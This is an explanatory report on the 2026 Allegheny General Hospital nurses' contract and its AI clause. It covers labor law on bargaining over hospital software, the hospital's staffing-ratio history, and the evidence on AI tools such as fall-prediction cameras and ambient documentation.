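# The AI clause in the Allegheny General Hospital nurses' contract of 2026

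## The hospital, the union and how a nurses' contract works

On October 26, 2026, nurses and nurse practitioners at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract with the hospital's owner, Allegheny Health Network. The contract covers about 1,500 people, runs through October 13, 2029, and includes the hospital's first agreement on artificial intelligence. The nurses' union, SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania, says the AI agreement protects staffing ratios and clinical judgment. A staffing ratio is the largest number of patients the hospital may assign to one nurse on a given kind of unit, and clinical judgment is a nurse's own professional assessment of a patient and decision about care. *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026), a report for the cooperative news site Pittsburgh Progress, listed the AI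 agreement well below staffing and pay. A week later, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette put it in a headline, *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

An AI clause, which the press also calls a "guardrail", is contract language that limits or sets conditions on an employer's use of artificial intelligence. Its value depends on what protections the nurses would have without it. Federal labor law already requires a hospital to bargain over many of the effects of new software on nurses' work. But that duty has large gaps, and the agency that enforces it will probably loosen one of its main rules while this contract is in force.

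### The parties

Allegheny General is a teaching hospital and trauma center on Pittsburgh's North Side. Its owner, Allegheny Health Network, is a nonprofit system that the insurer Highmark formed in 2013 around a struggling group of local hospitals. The parent company, Highmark Health, owns both the network and the insurer, so it collects premiums from many of the region's patients and also runs hospitals that treat them.

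The network's larger rival is UPMC, which grew out of the University of Pittsburgh's medical center and also sells insurance. In August 2025 the nurses at its Magee-Womens Hospital voted 402 to 305 to form a union (Troy, 2025, *UPMC Magee-Womens Hospital nurses bask in union win, await contract talks*). They have been bargaining for a first contract since January 2026. An Allegheny General flight nurse spoke at their rally in November (Goldstein, 2026, *Magee nurses rally to speed up contract talks with UPMC*). The two systems hire from the same pool of nurses, and terms that nurses win at one hospital tend to become demands at the other.

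SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania is the state's health care affiliate of the Service Employees International Union. It also represents nurses at West Penn, another Allegheny Health Network hospital, and a separate group of more than a thousand service and clerical workers at Allegheny General. SEIU Healthcare PA's *AGH Service and Clerical Workers Celebrate Historic New Contract* (2016) announced that group's first contract. Nurses and clerks have separate contracts because they belong to separate bargaining units, the groups of jobs that a union represents and a contract covers. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees private-sector unions, has treated registered nurses in acute-care hospitals as a unit of their own since 1989. The nurses' contract therefore doesn't cover software that takes over clerks' work, even if that software affects nurses.

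### How the two sides make and enforce a contract

The contract is formally a collective bargaining agreement, a binding agreement between an employer and a union on pay, staffing and working conditions for a fixed term. Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a party that wants to end or change a hospital contract must notify the other side 90 days before it expires and federal mediators 60 days before. The two sides must then meet at reasonable times and negotiate in good faith, but neither has to agree to anything. If the contract expires before they reach a new one, the employer must keep most of the old terms in place while talks continue.

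The union's main source of pressure is a strike. Members usually vote well before any walkout to let the bargaining committee decide whether to call one. Joesbury (2026), in *Union sets Oct. 15 deadline for AGH contract talks agreement*, reported on October 9 that the Allegheny General nurses would hold such a vote on October 15 unless they had a contract by then. They held the vote, and 99% voted yes. On the same ballot, the nurses also approved an informational picket, according to WPXI's *Allegheny General Hospital nurses vote to hold informational picket* (2026).

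Congress brought nonprofit hospitals under the Act in 1974. The same amendments require a union to give a health care institution and the federal mediators ten days' written notice of a strike or picketing, with the date and time. Most employers are not entitled to such notice. Nurses who strike without it lose the Act's protection, and the hospital may fire them. The ten days give managers time to hire replacements, postpone surgery and move patients, and they give negotiators a deadline. If the union had given notice the morning after its vote, a strike could lawfully have begun on October 26, the day the nurses instead ratified their deal.

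Ratification is the union members' vote on a tentative agreement. Federal law leaves it to each union's own rules, but nearly all unions hold one. If members vote "no", the negotiators resume bargaining.

Once the contract is in force, nurses and their union enforce it by filing grievances, which are formal complaints that the employer has broken it. The steps vary by contract, but typically a nurse or union representative files within a set number of days, a supervisor answers, and the union appeals an unsatisfactory answer to higher management. If that fails, the union can take the case to arbitration, where a neutral outsider makes a binding ruling. An individual nurse usually can't take a case to arbitration, because the union decides which cases to pursue. It has a legal duty not to decide arbitrarily or in bad faith.

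The two sides pick the arbitrator together, often by striking names from a list, and split the fee. At the hearing, the union has to prove that the hospital violated a specific provision. An arbitrator who agrees can order the hospital to stop, restore the earlier practice and pay nurses what they lost, within any limits the contract sets on remedies. Since a set of Supreme Court decisions in 1960, judges have refused to second-guess these rulings as long as the arbitrator was really interpreting the contract. In return for arbitration, the union ordinarily gives up the right to strike, its strongest source of leverage, for the length of the contract.

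That judge can apply only what the parties wrote in the contract. If the contract has no relevant provision, a nurse who objects to new software has no grievance to file, and the union has to rely on the statute.

### The duty to bargain over new software

The Act makes it an unfair labor practice for an employer to refuse to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment." Lawyers call these mandatory subjects. Before changing one, an employer must generally give the union notice and a chance to bargain, and it can act alone only after the talks reach a genuine deadlock. Other matters are management rights, the decisions that the contract or the law leaves to the employer. Whether buying software is a mandatory subject or a management right depends on what the software does. Most of the arguments on this question draw on two Supreme Court cases that were not about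 computers.

In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), a California manufacturer let its maintenance workers' contract expire and gave their jobs to an outside company, telling the union that further talks would be pointless. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had to bargain with the union over the decision. The same work continued in the same plant under similar conditions, and the manufacturer invested no new capital and did not change its business. It wanted to lower its labor costs, a problem a union can offer to help solve. The Court upheld an order requiring the manufacturer to resume the work itself and rehire the workers with back pay.

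Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit it. He wrote that some decisions that eliminate jobs still "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control," and gave investing in labor-saving machinery as one example. Employers have quoted the passage ever since.

The Supreme Court drew on Stewart's reasoning in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981). After a fee dispute with a Brooklyn nursing home, a cleaning contractor dropped the account and dismissed the 35 people who worked there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over ending the account. For decisions that are based on profitability but directly eliminate jobs, it required bargaining only where the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. The company still owed effects bargaining, in which an employer that may make a decision alone must bargain over its consequences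 for workers, such as severance pay, the order of layoffs and rights to other jobs. This bargaining has to happen early enough to make a difference. In a footnote, the Court declined to say how its test would apply to automation, leaving such cases to be decided on their particular facts.

In utilization review, a hospital's duty to bargain could depend on that footnote. Hospitals often employ nurses for this work, which involves reading patient charts to show an insurer that care was medically necessary. If a hospital handed the work to a vendor whose own nurses read the same charts, the case would be very close to *Fibreboard*, and the hospital would have to bargain before signing. If the vendor instead supplied a program that read the charts with hardly any people involved, the union would argue that the purpose was still to cut labor costs and that it could propose savings of its own.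 The hospital would answer that the program was the kind of labor-saving machinery Stewart described. The union's argument looks stronger if the hospital justifies the purchase mainly by the salaries it will save, and weaker if the software comes with a large investment or a real change in the service. Neither side could be sure of winning. If the hospital closed a whole line of service, with software as only part of the reason, the union could probably bargain only over the effects of the closure, under *First National Maintenance*.

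Most hospital software doesn't eliminate any job outright, and the union has a stronger position on such software. One example is a deterioration score, a number computed from a patient's record that estimates the risk of sepsis, collapse or death. A hospital that only displays the score may not have to bargain over it, because the Board requires a material and substantial change. But if the hospital requires nurses to respond to every alert within ten minutes and disciplines those who don't, it has made a work rule, which is a mandatory subject of bargaining under either decision. Ambient documentation, software that listens to a conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, is also a mandatory subject, at least if managers can use the recordings to judge the nurse. The Board already treats workplace cameras as a mandatory subject.

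The union can also demand information it reasonably needs to bargain or enforce its contract, and the employer must provide it. For a new tool, this could include the vendor agreement, test results or the planned effect on staffing. Without this right, nurses might not learn what a system does until after it has changed their shifts. A hospital that objects because the information contains a vendor's trade secrets must normally offer a compromise, such as disclosure under a confidentiality agreement.

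All of this gives the union a right to bargain but not a veto. If good-faith bargaining ends in deadlock, the hospital can go ahead, and during a contract the no-strike clause leaves the nurses with little to threaten. The Board cannot impose the terms it thinks fair, but it can order an employer to withdraw an unlawful change, resume bargaining and compensate workers for losses. For a failure to bargain over effects, the usual award is modest, with a minimum of about two weeks' pay.

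In February 2026 the Board declined to go further and make employers compensate workers for what bargaining might have won them (Bloomberg Law, *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies*, 2026). That case involved an employer contesting a union's election victory, unlike the situation at Allegheny General, but it suggests that a hospital that stalled in bargaining probably wouldn't have to pay such compensation either.

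### When a management-rights clause gives the duty away

A union can give up its right to bargain over a subject by contract, and employers often argue that it has. Nearly every contract has a management-rights clause, which typically reserves management's power to direct the workforce, set work rules and introduce new methods or equipment. Since 2019, the Board has twice changed its position on how specific that language must be to cover something like an AI system that no one at the bargaining table had heard of.

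For decades the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) required a "clear and unmistakable" waiver, meaning the employer had to show that the union had knowingly given up bargaining on the subject, either through explicit wording or a record of having discussed the point and conceded it. In *MV Transportation* (2019), a Republican majority replaced this with a "contract coverage" test, under which the Board first asks whether the employer's action falls within the ordinary meaning of something in the contract. If it does, the employer may act; otherwise, the Board looks for a waiver. The NLRB's *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard* announcement noted that several federal appeals courts had rejected the older rule, including the D.C. Circuit, which can review any Board decision.

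A Democratic majority restored the older rule in December 2024 in *Endurance Environmental Solutions*, the closest case in this line to a technology precedent. According to Vedder's *NLRB Weakens Ability of Employers to Rely on Management Rights Clauses*, a waste hauler installed cameras in its 400 trucks without bargaining and relied on its management-rights clause. The Board ruled for the union. Board chairman Lauren McFerran said in the NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard* that an employer must bargain over such changes "unless the union expressly yields its right." The dissenting member, Marvin Kaplan, thought the company had in fact bargained, and objected that union members drove only five or six of the trucks. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm for employers, concluded that broad management-rights language would probably no longer work as a defense.

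If a contract reserves the hospital's right to "introduce new methods and equipment" and to "establish work rules," the hospital has a good chance under *MV Transportation* of imposing the deterioration score and its ten-minute rule without bargaining with the union. Under *Endurance*, it probably has to bargain first, because neither phrase shows that the nurses gave up their right to bargain over automated alerts.

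*Endurance* still appears to be the governing rule in early December 2026, but it will probably be overruled. The Senate gave Republicans a 3–1 majority on the Board on August 7, and by custom the Board needs three votes to overrule a precedent. *A New NLRB Majority*, from the law firm Taft, predicts a return to *MV Transportation*, with the Board reversing precedents case by case over 12 to 24 months. The Board's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, also wants to return to *MV Transportation*. In her August 26 memo, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, Carey (2026) said she had already argued against *Endurance* in one pending case, but told regional offices to keep applying existing law until the Board changes it. The new majority's first reversal, in September, concerned workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

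The memo also includes two 2023 decisions that Carey intends to challenge, *Wendt* and *Tecnocap*, which made it harder for employers to defend a change as a continuation of past practice. Hospitals update their record systems constantly, mostly without bargaining. If the decisions are overturned, a hospital will more easily be able to present a new AI feature as another such update.

Even a union that wins under *Endurance* may have trouble enforcing the ruling. Kaplan warned in his dissent, which the NLRB (2024) summarized, that any party can take a Board ruling to the D.C. Circuit, which has already rejected the waiver rule. *Endurance* itself went to that court, and Law360's *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC v. NLRB* page describes the Board defending its decision in June 2025 despite the court's known doubts.

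The case also took three years and nine months, longer than the whole term of the Allegheny General contract. The NLRB's *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC* docket shows that the Teamsters filed their charge in March 2021, a judge ruled in February 2022, and the Board ruled in December 2024. The case may have been unusually slow, since the Board used it to rewrite the law, but the agency has also been working through a serious backlog. Carey counted 9,247 investigations completed since January and said this had cut the backlog by a little more than half. The Magee-Womens nurses are now waiting too. *Magee-Womens nurses file unfair labor practice charges against UPMC* (Weiss, 2026) reports that they accused UPMC of unfair labor practices on December 1. They have no contract yet, so they can't take their complaint to an arbitrator.

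### What a written AI clause adds

The statute gives nurses a bargaining process, but a contract clause can also set a rule. If a hospital promises that software will not raise the number of patients per nurse, the promise holds whether or not talks would have ended in deadlock, and the union doesn't have to show that the purchase was a mandatory subject. The hospital can also bind itself on matters that Stewart would have left entirely to management. Because the Act forbids changing a mandatory term mid-contract without the other side's consent, the hospital cannot bargain to a deadlock and then drop the promise.

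The clause also moves the dispute from the Labor Board to an arbitrator, who decides what the hospital agreed to, usually within months, or a year or so in slow cases. The decision depends much less on which political party controls the Board. With *Endurance* likely to be overruled before 2029, this is probably the strongest practical reason for nurses to want something in writing now.

Some of the protection predates any AI clause. If a contract already fixes a staffing ratio, the hospital cannot exceed it, whether the recommendation to do so comes from a computer or a manager. Specific AI language could settle questions the ratio leaves open, such as whether a nurse watching by video counts toward it. But few ordinary contract provisions cover clinical judgment. A nurse disciplined for overriding an algorithm could argue that the hospital lacked just cause, the usual contractual standard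 for discipline, but only after the hospital had imposed the discipline.

A clause can also leave nurses worse off than having none, if it replaces the union's right to bargain, slow and uncertain as that is, with something weaker. Suppose it lets the hospital introduce AI tools after thirty days' notice and a committee meeting. Under the contract-coverage test, a hospital that did both could argue that the contract covers the subject and that it owes no further bargaining. If the wording is explicit enough, the same argument might succeed even under *Endurance*.

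## Staffing ratios at Allegheny General before AI, to 2024

The staffing ratios that the AI clause is said to protect go back about twenty years. When Allegheny General's nurses formed their union in 1999, "nobody had staffing standards in the state," one of them, Myra Taylor, told TribLive in March 2026. The hospital's *Agreement* (2003) with SEIU District 1199P, a three-year contract that took effect that October, includes a procedure for setting ratios.

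Under that contract, committees of managers and staff nurses reviewed each work area's patient numbers, overtime, turnover and safety records, and recommended a ratio. A hospital-wide committee with up to five members from each side then set the ratio by agreement. If the two sides couldn't agree, the hospital set it, though the first ratio could not allow more patients per nurse than the area's existing standard. The hospital then had to follow the ratio consistently, and assign fewer patients per nurse when patients needed more complex care or the unit was busier. The contract excused a shortfall only for an unforeseen emergency on an isolated shift. A short-staffed nurse could declare a "staffing alert" on a standard form, and managers then had to confer at once about fixing the problem.

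The 2003 contract also listed "utilization of technology" among the matters reserved to management. If a significant technological advance made a new ratio necessary, the two sides had to go through the committees again, and if they still disagreed, the hospital would decide. The guarantee against a worse ratio applied only to the first ratio. So the hospital could have argued that a new monitoring system let each nurse safely take another patient, and after some months of meetings it might have imposed the change. The union could have answered, probably before an arbitrator, that the system didn't make the change necessary. Later contracts may have reworded this. If they didn't, a clause that bars software from raising the ratios would close a gap.

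Another provision helped the union by preserving the right to bargain over changes unless the contract gave it up in "clear and explicit" wording. That is close to the standard the Labor Board restored in *Endurance*. If the current contract still has this provision, the nurses have less to lose when the Board changes its test.

### The contracts of 2017, 2020 and 2023

By 2017 the contract had ratios for every inpatient unit. That October, most of the hospital's 1,300 registered nurses approved a new agreement that improved the ratios, according to SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania's *1,300 AGH Nurses Approve New Contract!* (2017). The 2023 contract only changed existing ratios, though some later press accounts, including Troy's *Facing burnout, stress and shortages, Pa. nurses push to limit patient workload* (2025), date the ratios to that year.

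Less is public about the terms of the 2020 contract. It covered about 1,200 nurses by the summer of 2023, when Ritenbaugh (2023) reported on their complaints in *AGH nurses urge call for staffing, safety improvements as negotiations loom*. Katrina Rectenwald, the union's chapter president, called the 2020 agreement "a tremendous contract" but said the three years since had been the hardest of the nurses' careers. Experienced nurses had left, and those who stayed were picking up extra shifts and training traveling nurses who earned three times as much.

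In 2023 the union therefore asked for pay that would keep people at the hospital. The two sides settled after a 26-hour final session. WESA's *Allegheny General Hospital nurses ratify contract with average 23% pay bump* (2023) reports that the deal came just hours before a scheduled strike vote. Raises averaged 23% over three years, and the starting rate for a nurse with a bachelor's degree would be at least $40 an hour by the end of the contract. One nurse, Angie Noel, was making $31.26 an hour at the time, according to Ritenbaugh's *AGH, nurses strike deal on 3-year contract* (2023).

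The other staffing terms appear in SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania's *Union nurses at Allegheny General Hospital ratify historic contract* (2023). The hospital promised to hire 70 pool nurses, trained to work in several departments, to depend less on agencies. It also agreed to pair "sister units" so that nurses sent to cover a gap on another unit would more often go to a clinically similar one. Ratios improved on some units, but neither this announcement nor the union's 2017 one listed them by unit.

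### How the 2023 deal spread

Nurses at other hospitals copied the deal, as the Allegheny General nurses had intended. PublicSource reported that in the summer of 2023 the Allegheny General nurses told colleagues from other hospitals on a mass Zoom call that they wanted to be "the tip of the spear" and were asking for $40 an hour. John Hobdy, a nurse at UPMC's psychiatric hospital, remembered people calling that crazy. After the Allegheny General nurses won $40 an hour, they advised others whose contracts were about to expire and shared examples of contract language.

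Two more Allegheny Health Network hospitals settled within days of each other in September 2024, with contracts modeled on Allegheny General's, according to People's World's *Strike plans lead to two ‘historic’ contracts for 1100 Pittsburgh-area hospital nurses*. Allegheny Valley Hospital's contract covered more than 450 nurses and other staff, raised pay by an average of 16%, and set a minimum of $40 an hour for most of the nurses by the end of its term, Becker's reported. At West Penn, nearly 700 nurses could vote on a contract with an average raise of 24%, and 90% of those who voted approved it. It guaranteed $40 an hour for every nurse and $50 for those with 20 years of experience. SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania's *West Penn Nurses Announce Landmark New Agreement* (2024) also lists improved staffing standards for every department.

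West Penn is the best local evidence that such limits can work. Its nurses had won minimum staffing levels in their first contract, in 2021. Kathleen Jae, who works in a post-surgery unit there, told Troy that she used to have up to eight patients and now has no more than five, and that managers had been "remarkably compliant." The union says the number of nurses at West Penn rose from 597 to 675 between January 2024 and January 2025, and credits the new contract. The network didn't confirm the figures and pointed to other recruitment efforts. The contract took effect only in September, so it can't explain the whole increase.

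Nurses have had a harder time winning staffing ratios at UPMC. According to Mayo's *Pittsburgh nurses are fighting for better staffing ratios*, the Magee-Womens nurses based their staffing proposals on the ratios at Allegheny General and West Penn. On November 19, 2026, Goldstein reported that staffing levels were still unresolved.

### Why Pennsylvania has no ratio law

Pennsylvania nurses bargain for staffing ratios one hospital at a time because no state law sets them. California has had such a law since 2004, and the last phase of Oregon's took effect in 2026. Pennsylvania came closest to passing one in 2023 with the Patient Safety Act (House Bill 106), sponsored by Republican Thomas Mehaffie.

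The bill would have limited a nurse to two patients in intensive care, three on telemetry (continuous heart monitoring) units, and four in emergency departments and on general medical-surgical wards. The same section, reproduced in Penn LDI (2023), would have barred hospitals from substituting cameras for a nurse's direct observation or a bedside sitter. That would have restricted telesitting, in which one person watches several patients by camera from another room. According to BillTrack50's *PA HB106*, the state health department could have fined hospitals that broke the rules or suspended their licenses.

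In the previous session, the Republican chair of the House Health Committee had refused to advance a similar measure. With Democrats in charge, the committee approved this one 12–9 on party lines (Times Observer, *Health Committee moves nurse staffing bill forward*, 2023). The full House passed it 119–84 on June 28, 2023, with nineteen Republicans voting for it and two Democrats against (Hall, *Pa. nurses celebrate passage of Patient Safety Act in state House*). Hospitals then lobbied hard against it, with a statewide texting campaign that warned of closures. The bill never left committee in the Senate and died when the session ended in 2024.

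One of the two Democrats was Arvind Venkat, an emergency physician who represents a suburb of Pittsburgh. He thinks a statewide rule is too rigid because the number and condition of patients can change greatly, and he prefers that nurses negotiate ratios at each hospital. Allegheny Health Network also opposes government-mandated ratios, although it has signed contracts that include ratios.

In May 2026 Senator Maria Collett, a nurse, was still urging the Senate majority to pass a version of the act (Pennsylvania Senate Democrats, 2026). By October, Mehaffie was promising to reintroduce his bill in the next session, according to Penn LDI's *Pennsylvania Nurses Are Overloaded, Putting Patients at Risk* (2026). The 2025–26 session ended on November 30, so supporters have to start over in 2027. The 2023 bill gave hospitals a year to comply, so a similar law would probably not take effect before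 2028, well into the current Allegheny General contract.

### The evidence that ratios save lives

The bill's supporters relied heavily on research by Linda Aiken, a nursing professor at the University of Pennsylvania. In her best-known study, published in 2002, Aiken and colleagues combined a survey of 10,184 nurses with records of 232,342 surgical patients at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. After adjusting for differences among patients and hospitals, they found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of a patient dying within 30 days and 23% higher odds of a nurse being burned out. A hospital with eight patients per nurse would have about five more deaths per thousand surgical patients than one with four.

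That study compared hospitals at one point in time, and hospitals with more nurses may be better in other ways that the adjustments missed. A better test came later from Queensland, Australia, which in 2016 limited medical-surgical wards at 27 public hospitals to four patients per nurse by day and seven at night. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared those hospitals with 28 others before the change and two years after it, using records of nearly half a million patients. The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and did not change significantly in the rest. The researchers estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost. The government had chosen which hospitals had ratios, so this wasn't a randomized trial.

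Other researchers compared each ward with itself from day to day, which removes lasting differences between hospitals. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, an English study of 138,133 patients, found that the hazard of death rose by 3% for every day a patient spent on a ward with fewer registered-nurse hours than its average. Using staff rosters from three hospitals, Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022) found in *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* that one more 12-hour shift by a registered nurse was associated with about 10% lower odds of a patient dying. They found no such association for agency nurses. If that holds in Pittsburgh, the 70 pool nurses in the 2023 contract may matter as much as the ratios.

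The case that more nurses prevent deaths is now strong. It is much less clear that the limit should be four patients per nurse rather than five, and no published study appears to have measured how Allegheny General's own ratios affected its patients. Hospitals elsewhere in the state have plenty of room to improve, though. Penn LDI cites a recent study that found an average of 5.9 patients per nurse on Pennsylvania's medical-surgical units, and as many as nine at some hospitals.

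### The objection that patients differ

Hospitals object that a fixed ratio does not account for how sick the patients are. Four people recovering from routine surgery may need less care than two who are deteriorating. UPMC calls ratios rigid, and Hope Waltenbaugh, Allegheny Health Network's interim chief nurse executive in 2025, said that mandates also leave out the layout of the unit and the experience of its nurses.

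Defenders of ratios usually reply that they set only a maximum number of patients per nurse. House Bill 106 required hospitals to add staff above the minimum according to patients' needs, and Allegheny General's 2003 contract required fewer patients per nurse when care was more complex. These rules provide for wards full of very sick patients, but they don't help a hospital that must still staff to the limit on an easy night, or one that can't find enough nurses. At Heritage Valley's hospital in Beaver, which has had ratios since 2010, the chief nursing officer says emergency patients sometimes wait longer for a room so that the hospital can stay within the ratios.

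Hospitals could instead staff by acuity, a measure of how much nursing each patient needs. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals, partly supports this. Patients needed an average of 4.5 hours of nursing a day, but the wards had only 2.6 hours available, a shortfall that nurses also complain about. Where staffing covered more than 90% of the need, the risk of death was 59% lower. The study was cross-sectional, so an effect that large probably also reflects other differences between patients.

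Acuity is hard to measure. Mayo, who studies health care teams at Carnegie Mellon University, writes that acuity models remain imperfect even with AI and electronic records, and that a nurse's own sense of being overloaded predicts missed care better than the models do. Nurses have a good reason to keep a fixed ratio even if the hospital's software improves. A ratio is crude, but a nurse can check it by counting her patients, while she can't easily check a score that the software calculates.

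### Proving and paying for a violation

*AGH nurses emphasize need for safe staffing levels* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that Allegheny General nurses rallied in August 2026 to demand that the network follow the ratios it had already agreed to. Proving a pattern of violations takes months of records. Nurses in New York have taken many such disputes to arbitration. In a 2023 case at Mount Sinai Hospital, intensive care nurses tracked staffing and acuity for several months. The arbitrator heard their testimony and reviewed protest forms they had filed. NYSNA's *Mount Sinai Critical Care Nurses Win Safe Staffing Enforcement Award* (2023) reports that the arbitrator awarded them $220,000 and ordered the hospital to hire more nurses.

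In February 2026 an arbitrator found that NewYork-Presbyterian had broken its contract's staffing rules 614 times over 17 months in one pediatric intensive care unit, and awarded the nurses $399,829, according to NYC CLC's *NewYork-Presbyterian Slammed With Almost $400K in Financial Remedies to RNs*. The award was only about $651 per violation.

This is roughly what the hospital would have paid one more nurse for one shift. An arbitrator explicitly used that measure at NYU Langone's Brooklyn hospital, ordering the hospital to split each missing nurse's pay among the nurses who had worked the shift. The nurses' union there, UFT, said the hospital had lost its financial incentive to short-staff, but the hospital still saves money unless nurses document every short shift and win every case.

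The staffing article in Allegheny General's 2003 contract specified no payment for an understaffed shift. The union could have used the staffing alert forms as evidence, but it would still have had to persuade an arbitrator that the nurses were owed money.

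## AI tools in Pittsburgh's hospitals and what studies of them found

While Allegheny General's nurses were pressing for the ratios they had already won, American hospitals were adopting AI faster than they had planned. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, the kind that writes text. In 2024, 32% had generative AI and another 25% expected to adopt it within a year.

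The estimates come from a survey of 2,203 hospitals, in which a hospital could count as a user even if it had AI in only one clinic. Ambient documentation was the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. Predicting inpatients' health risks, a category that includes sepsis scores, was next at 70%. A third of hospitals had software that summarizes a patient's chart for nursing handoffs, when one shift briefs the next. Hospitals that belong to a larger system, as Allegheny General does, were more likely to use AI than independent ones.

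*Nurses’ daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reported in late October that nurses' daily use of AI had doubled to 32%, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative tasks. Some of that is probably nurses opening a chatbot on their own, which raises different questions from software that the hospital requires.

Hospitals' testing of AI tools has not kept up with their buying. In August 2026, UPMC published a survey of health system leaders by its Center for Connected Medicine and the research firm KLAS. Of the organizations surveyed, 92% said they evaluate outside AI tools before deploying them, but only 44% had a dedicated testing environment, and 63% called their approach to AI developing or ad hoc. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports a sample of only 25 executives, so the 44% represents 11 people. Some executives said they had trouble validating AI that was built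 into a larger vendor product or was hard to test on their own data. That matters for nurses because much of the AI they work with is built into the hospital's record system.

UPMC has built a platform called Ahavi that runs outside models on de-identified patient records before the models reach patients. The other UPMC-related tools that PublicSource described in 2026 are for pathologists. One, from the company Ibex, looks for cancer in digitized prostate biopsies and was still in a research phase. Bedside nurses are unlikely to use it, but the tools at Allegheny Health Network are much closer to their work.

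### Cameras in patients' rooms

Allegheny Health Network is installing cameras from the company care.ai in its hospital rooms. By mid-2026 it had equipped about two thirds of the rooms and expected to finish by the end of the year. PublicSource reported these figures only for the network as a whole.

The cameras allow video calls between staff and patients. Richard Medford, the network's chief digital information officer, said it had not yet adopted that feature but intended to, so that specialists in Pittsburgh could see patients at its more remote hospitals. A photograph the network gave PublicSource shows a patient in bed talking with a nurse on a wall screen, so the network may also plan for nurses to make these calls.

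The cameras' other function, predicting falls, is already in use. Software continuously analyzes the picture for signs that a patient is at risk of falling and alerts a nurse or another clinician. Medford said the alert comes 45 seconds before the fall, but his own network had bought the product, and PublicSource reported no error rate with his claim. Even if the figure is right, 45 seconds is enough time for a nurse in the hallway but may not be for one who is halfway through changing another patient's dressing.

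The cameras also allow telesitting on a larger scale. Hospitals have traditionally placed a sitter, often a nursing assistant, in the room with a patient who is confused or likely to fall. A telesitter watches by camera instead, and can usually speak to the patient and call the ward. Medford said one nurse can now monitor 20 patients at a time.

If each of those patients would otherwise have had a sitter, the hospital needs 19 fewer people on every shift. But few hospitals could ever have staffed 20 sitters, and a camera is an improvement for a patient who would have had no one watching. The telesitter can't catch a falling patient, and when talking to the patient doesn't work, she has to send a bedside nurse who already has a full assignment.

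How much work the alerts create depends mostly on how often they are wrong. The numbers in the following example are assumed and do not describe care.ai's product. Suppose patients fall 3 times per 1,000 patient-days (one patient in the hospital for one day is one patient-day), and the software checks each patient once a day. Suppose also that it has 90% sensitivity, meaning it raises an alarm for 90% of the patients who will fall, and 95% specificity, meaning it raises no alarm for 95% of those who will not.

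Over 1,000 patient-days, the software would catch 2.7 of the 3 falls. It would also raise false alarms on 5% of the other 997 patient-days, or about 50 in total, so about one alarm in 19 would be real. A telesitter with 20 patients would see roughly one false alarm a day and a real one every two to three weeks.

One false alarm a day is tolerable. Cameras monitor patients continuously, though, and if the software assessed each patient every hour with the same specificity, those 20 patients would set off about 24 false alarms a day. With one assessment a day, raising the specificity to 99.5% would cut the false alarms from 50 to 5, and about a third of all alarms would then be real. The vendor could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate in all these cases, so a union that uses its right to request information should ask for the number of alarms per patient per day.

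To judge the cameras, the hospital would have to compare fall rates on similar wards with and without them, and record how often nurses had to leave other patients to respond. Counting alarms isn't enough, because when a nurse arrives in time to prevent a fall, the alarm looks false in the records.

A camera pointed at a patient also records the nurse. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports on a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing staff described behavioral tracking at work. PublicSource did not report whether Allegheny Health Network stores the video or lets managers use it to evaluate staff. If managers can use it that way, the union has a strong claim to bargain over it.

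### Ambient documentation

Allegheny Health Network's ambient documentation software comes from Abridge, a Pittsburgh company founded in 2018. Highmark Health announced in August 2025 that it would deploy the software across the network. According to Abridge (2025), the clinician gets the patient's consent and records the conversation on a phone or computer. The software then drafts a note and links its statements to the source material so that the clinician can check them. The clinician edits the draft and submits it to the patient's record.

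Some of the network's doctors already liked Abridge. Laxmi Shah, a neurologist who began using it there in 2024, told PublicSource that it was "astoundingly accurate" for her and that she finished her notes before going home. In the network's own tests of such software, 92% of patients felt that their providers were more attentive. Those patients had agreed to be recorded, and the announcement of the results included no comparison group.

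The rollout began at outpatient locations. The network plans to extend it to every hospital, and to nurses as well as doctors. Nurse practitioners will probably get it before bedside nurses, because they write much the same notes as doctors. The Allegheny General contract also covers nurse practitioners.

The best evidence on workload comes from studies of doctors. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review from August 2026, found 13 studies of how ambient documentation affects workload and burnout, including two randomized trials. In one trial, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual methods. On a 400-point scale, physicians reported task loads 39.9 points lower with DAX Copilot and 31.7 points lower with Nabla. The trial did not test Abridge, although Abridge and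 DAX Copilot dominate the research overall.

It is less clear that the software saves much time. The review's combined estimate was a small reduction in documentation time, but the margin of error was wide enough to include an increase. Another review, *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, cites earlier analyses that found a larger and more certain saving. It also cites a study at several sites in which clinicians spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled patients, or just under 3% of the day. A doctor who used to finish notes at home would notice that saving, but it wouldn't relieve a staffing shortage.

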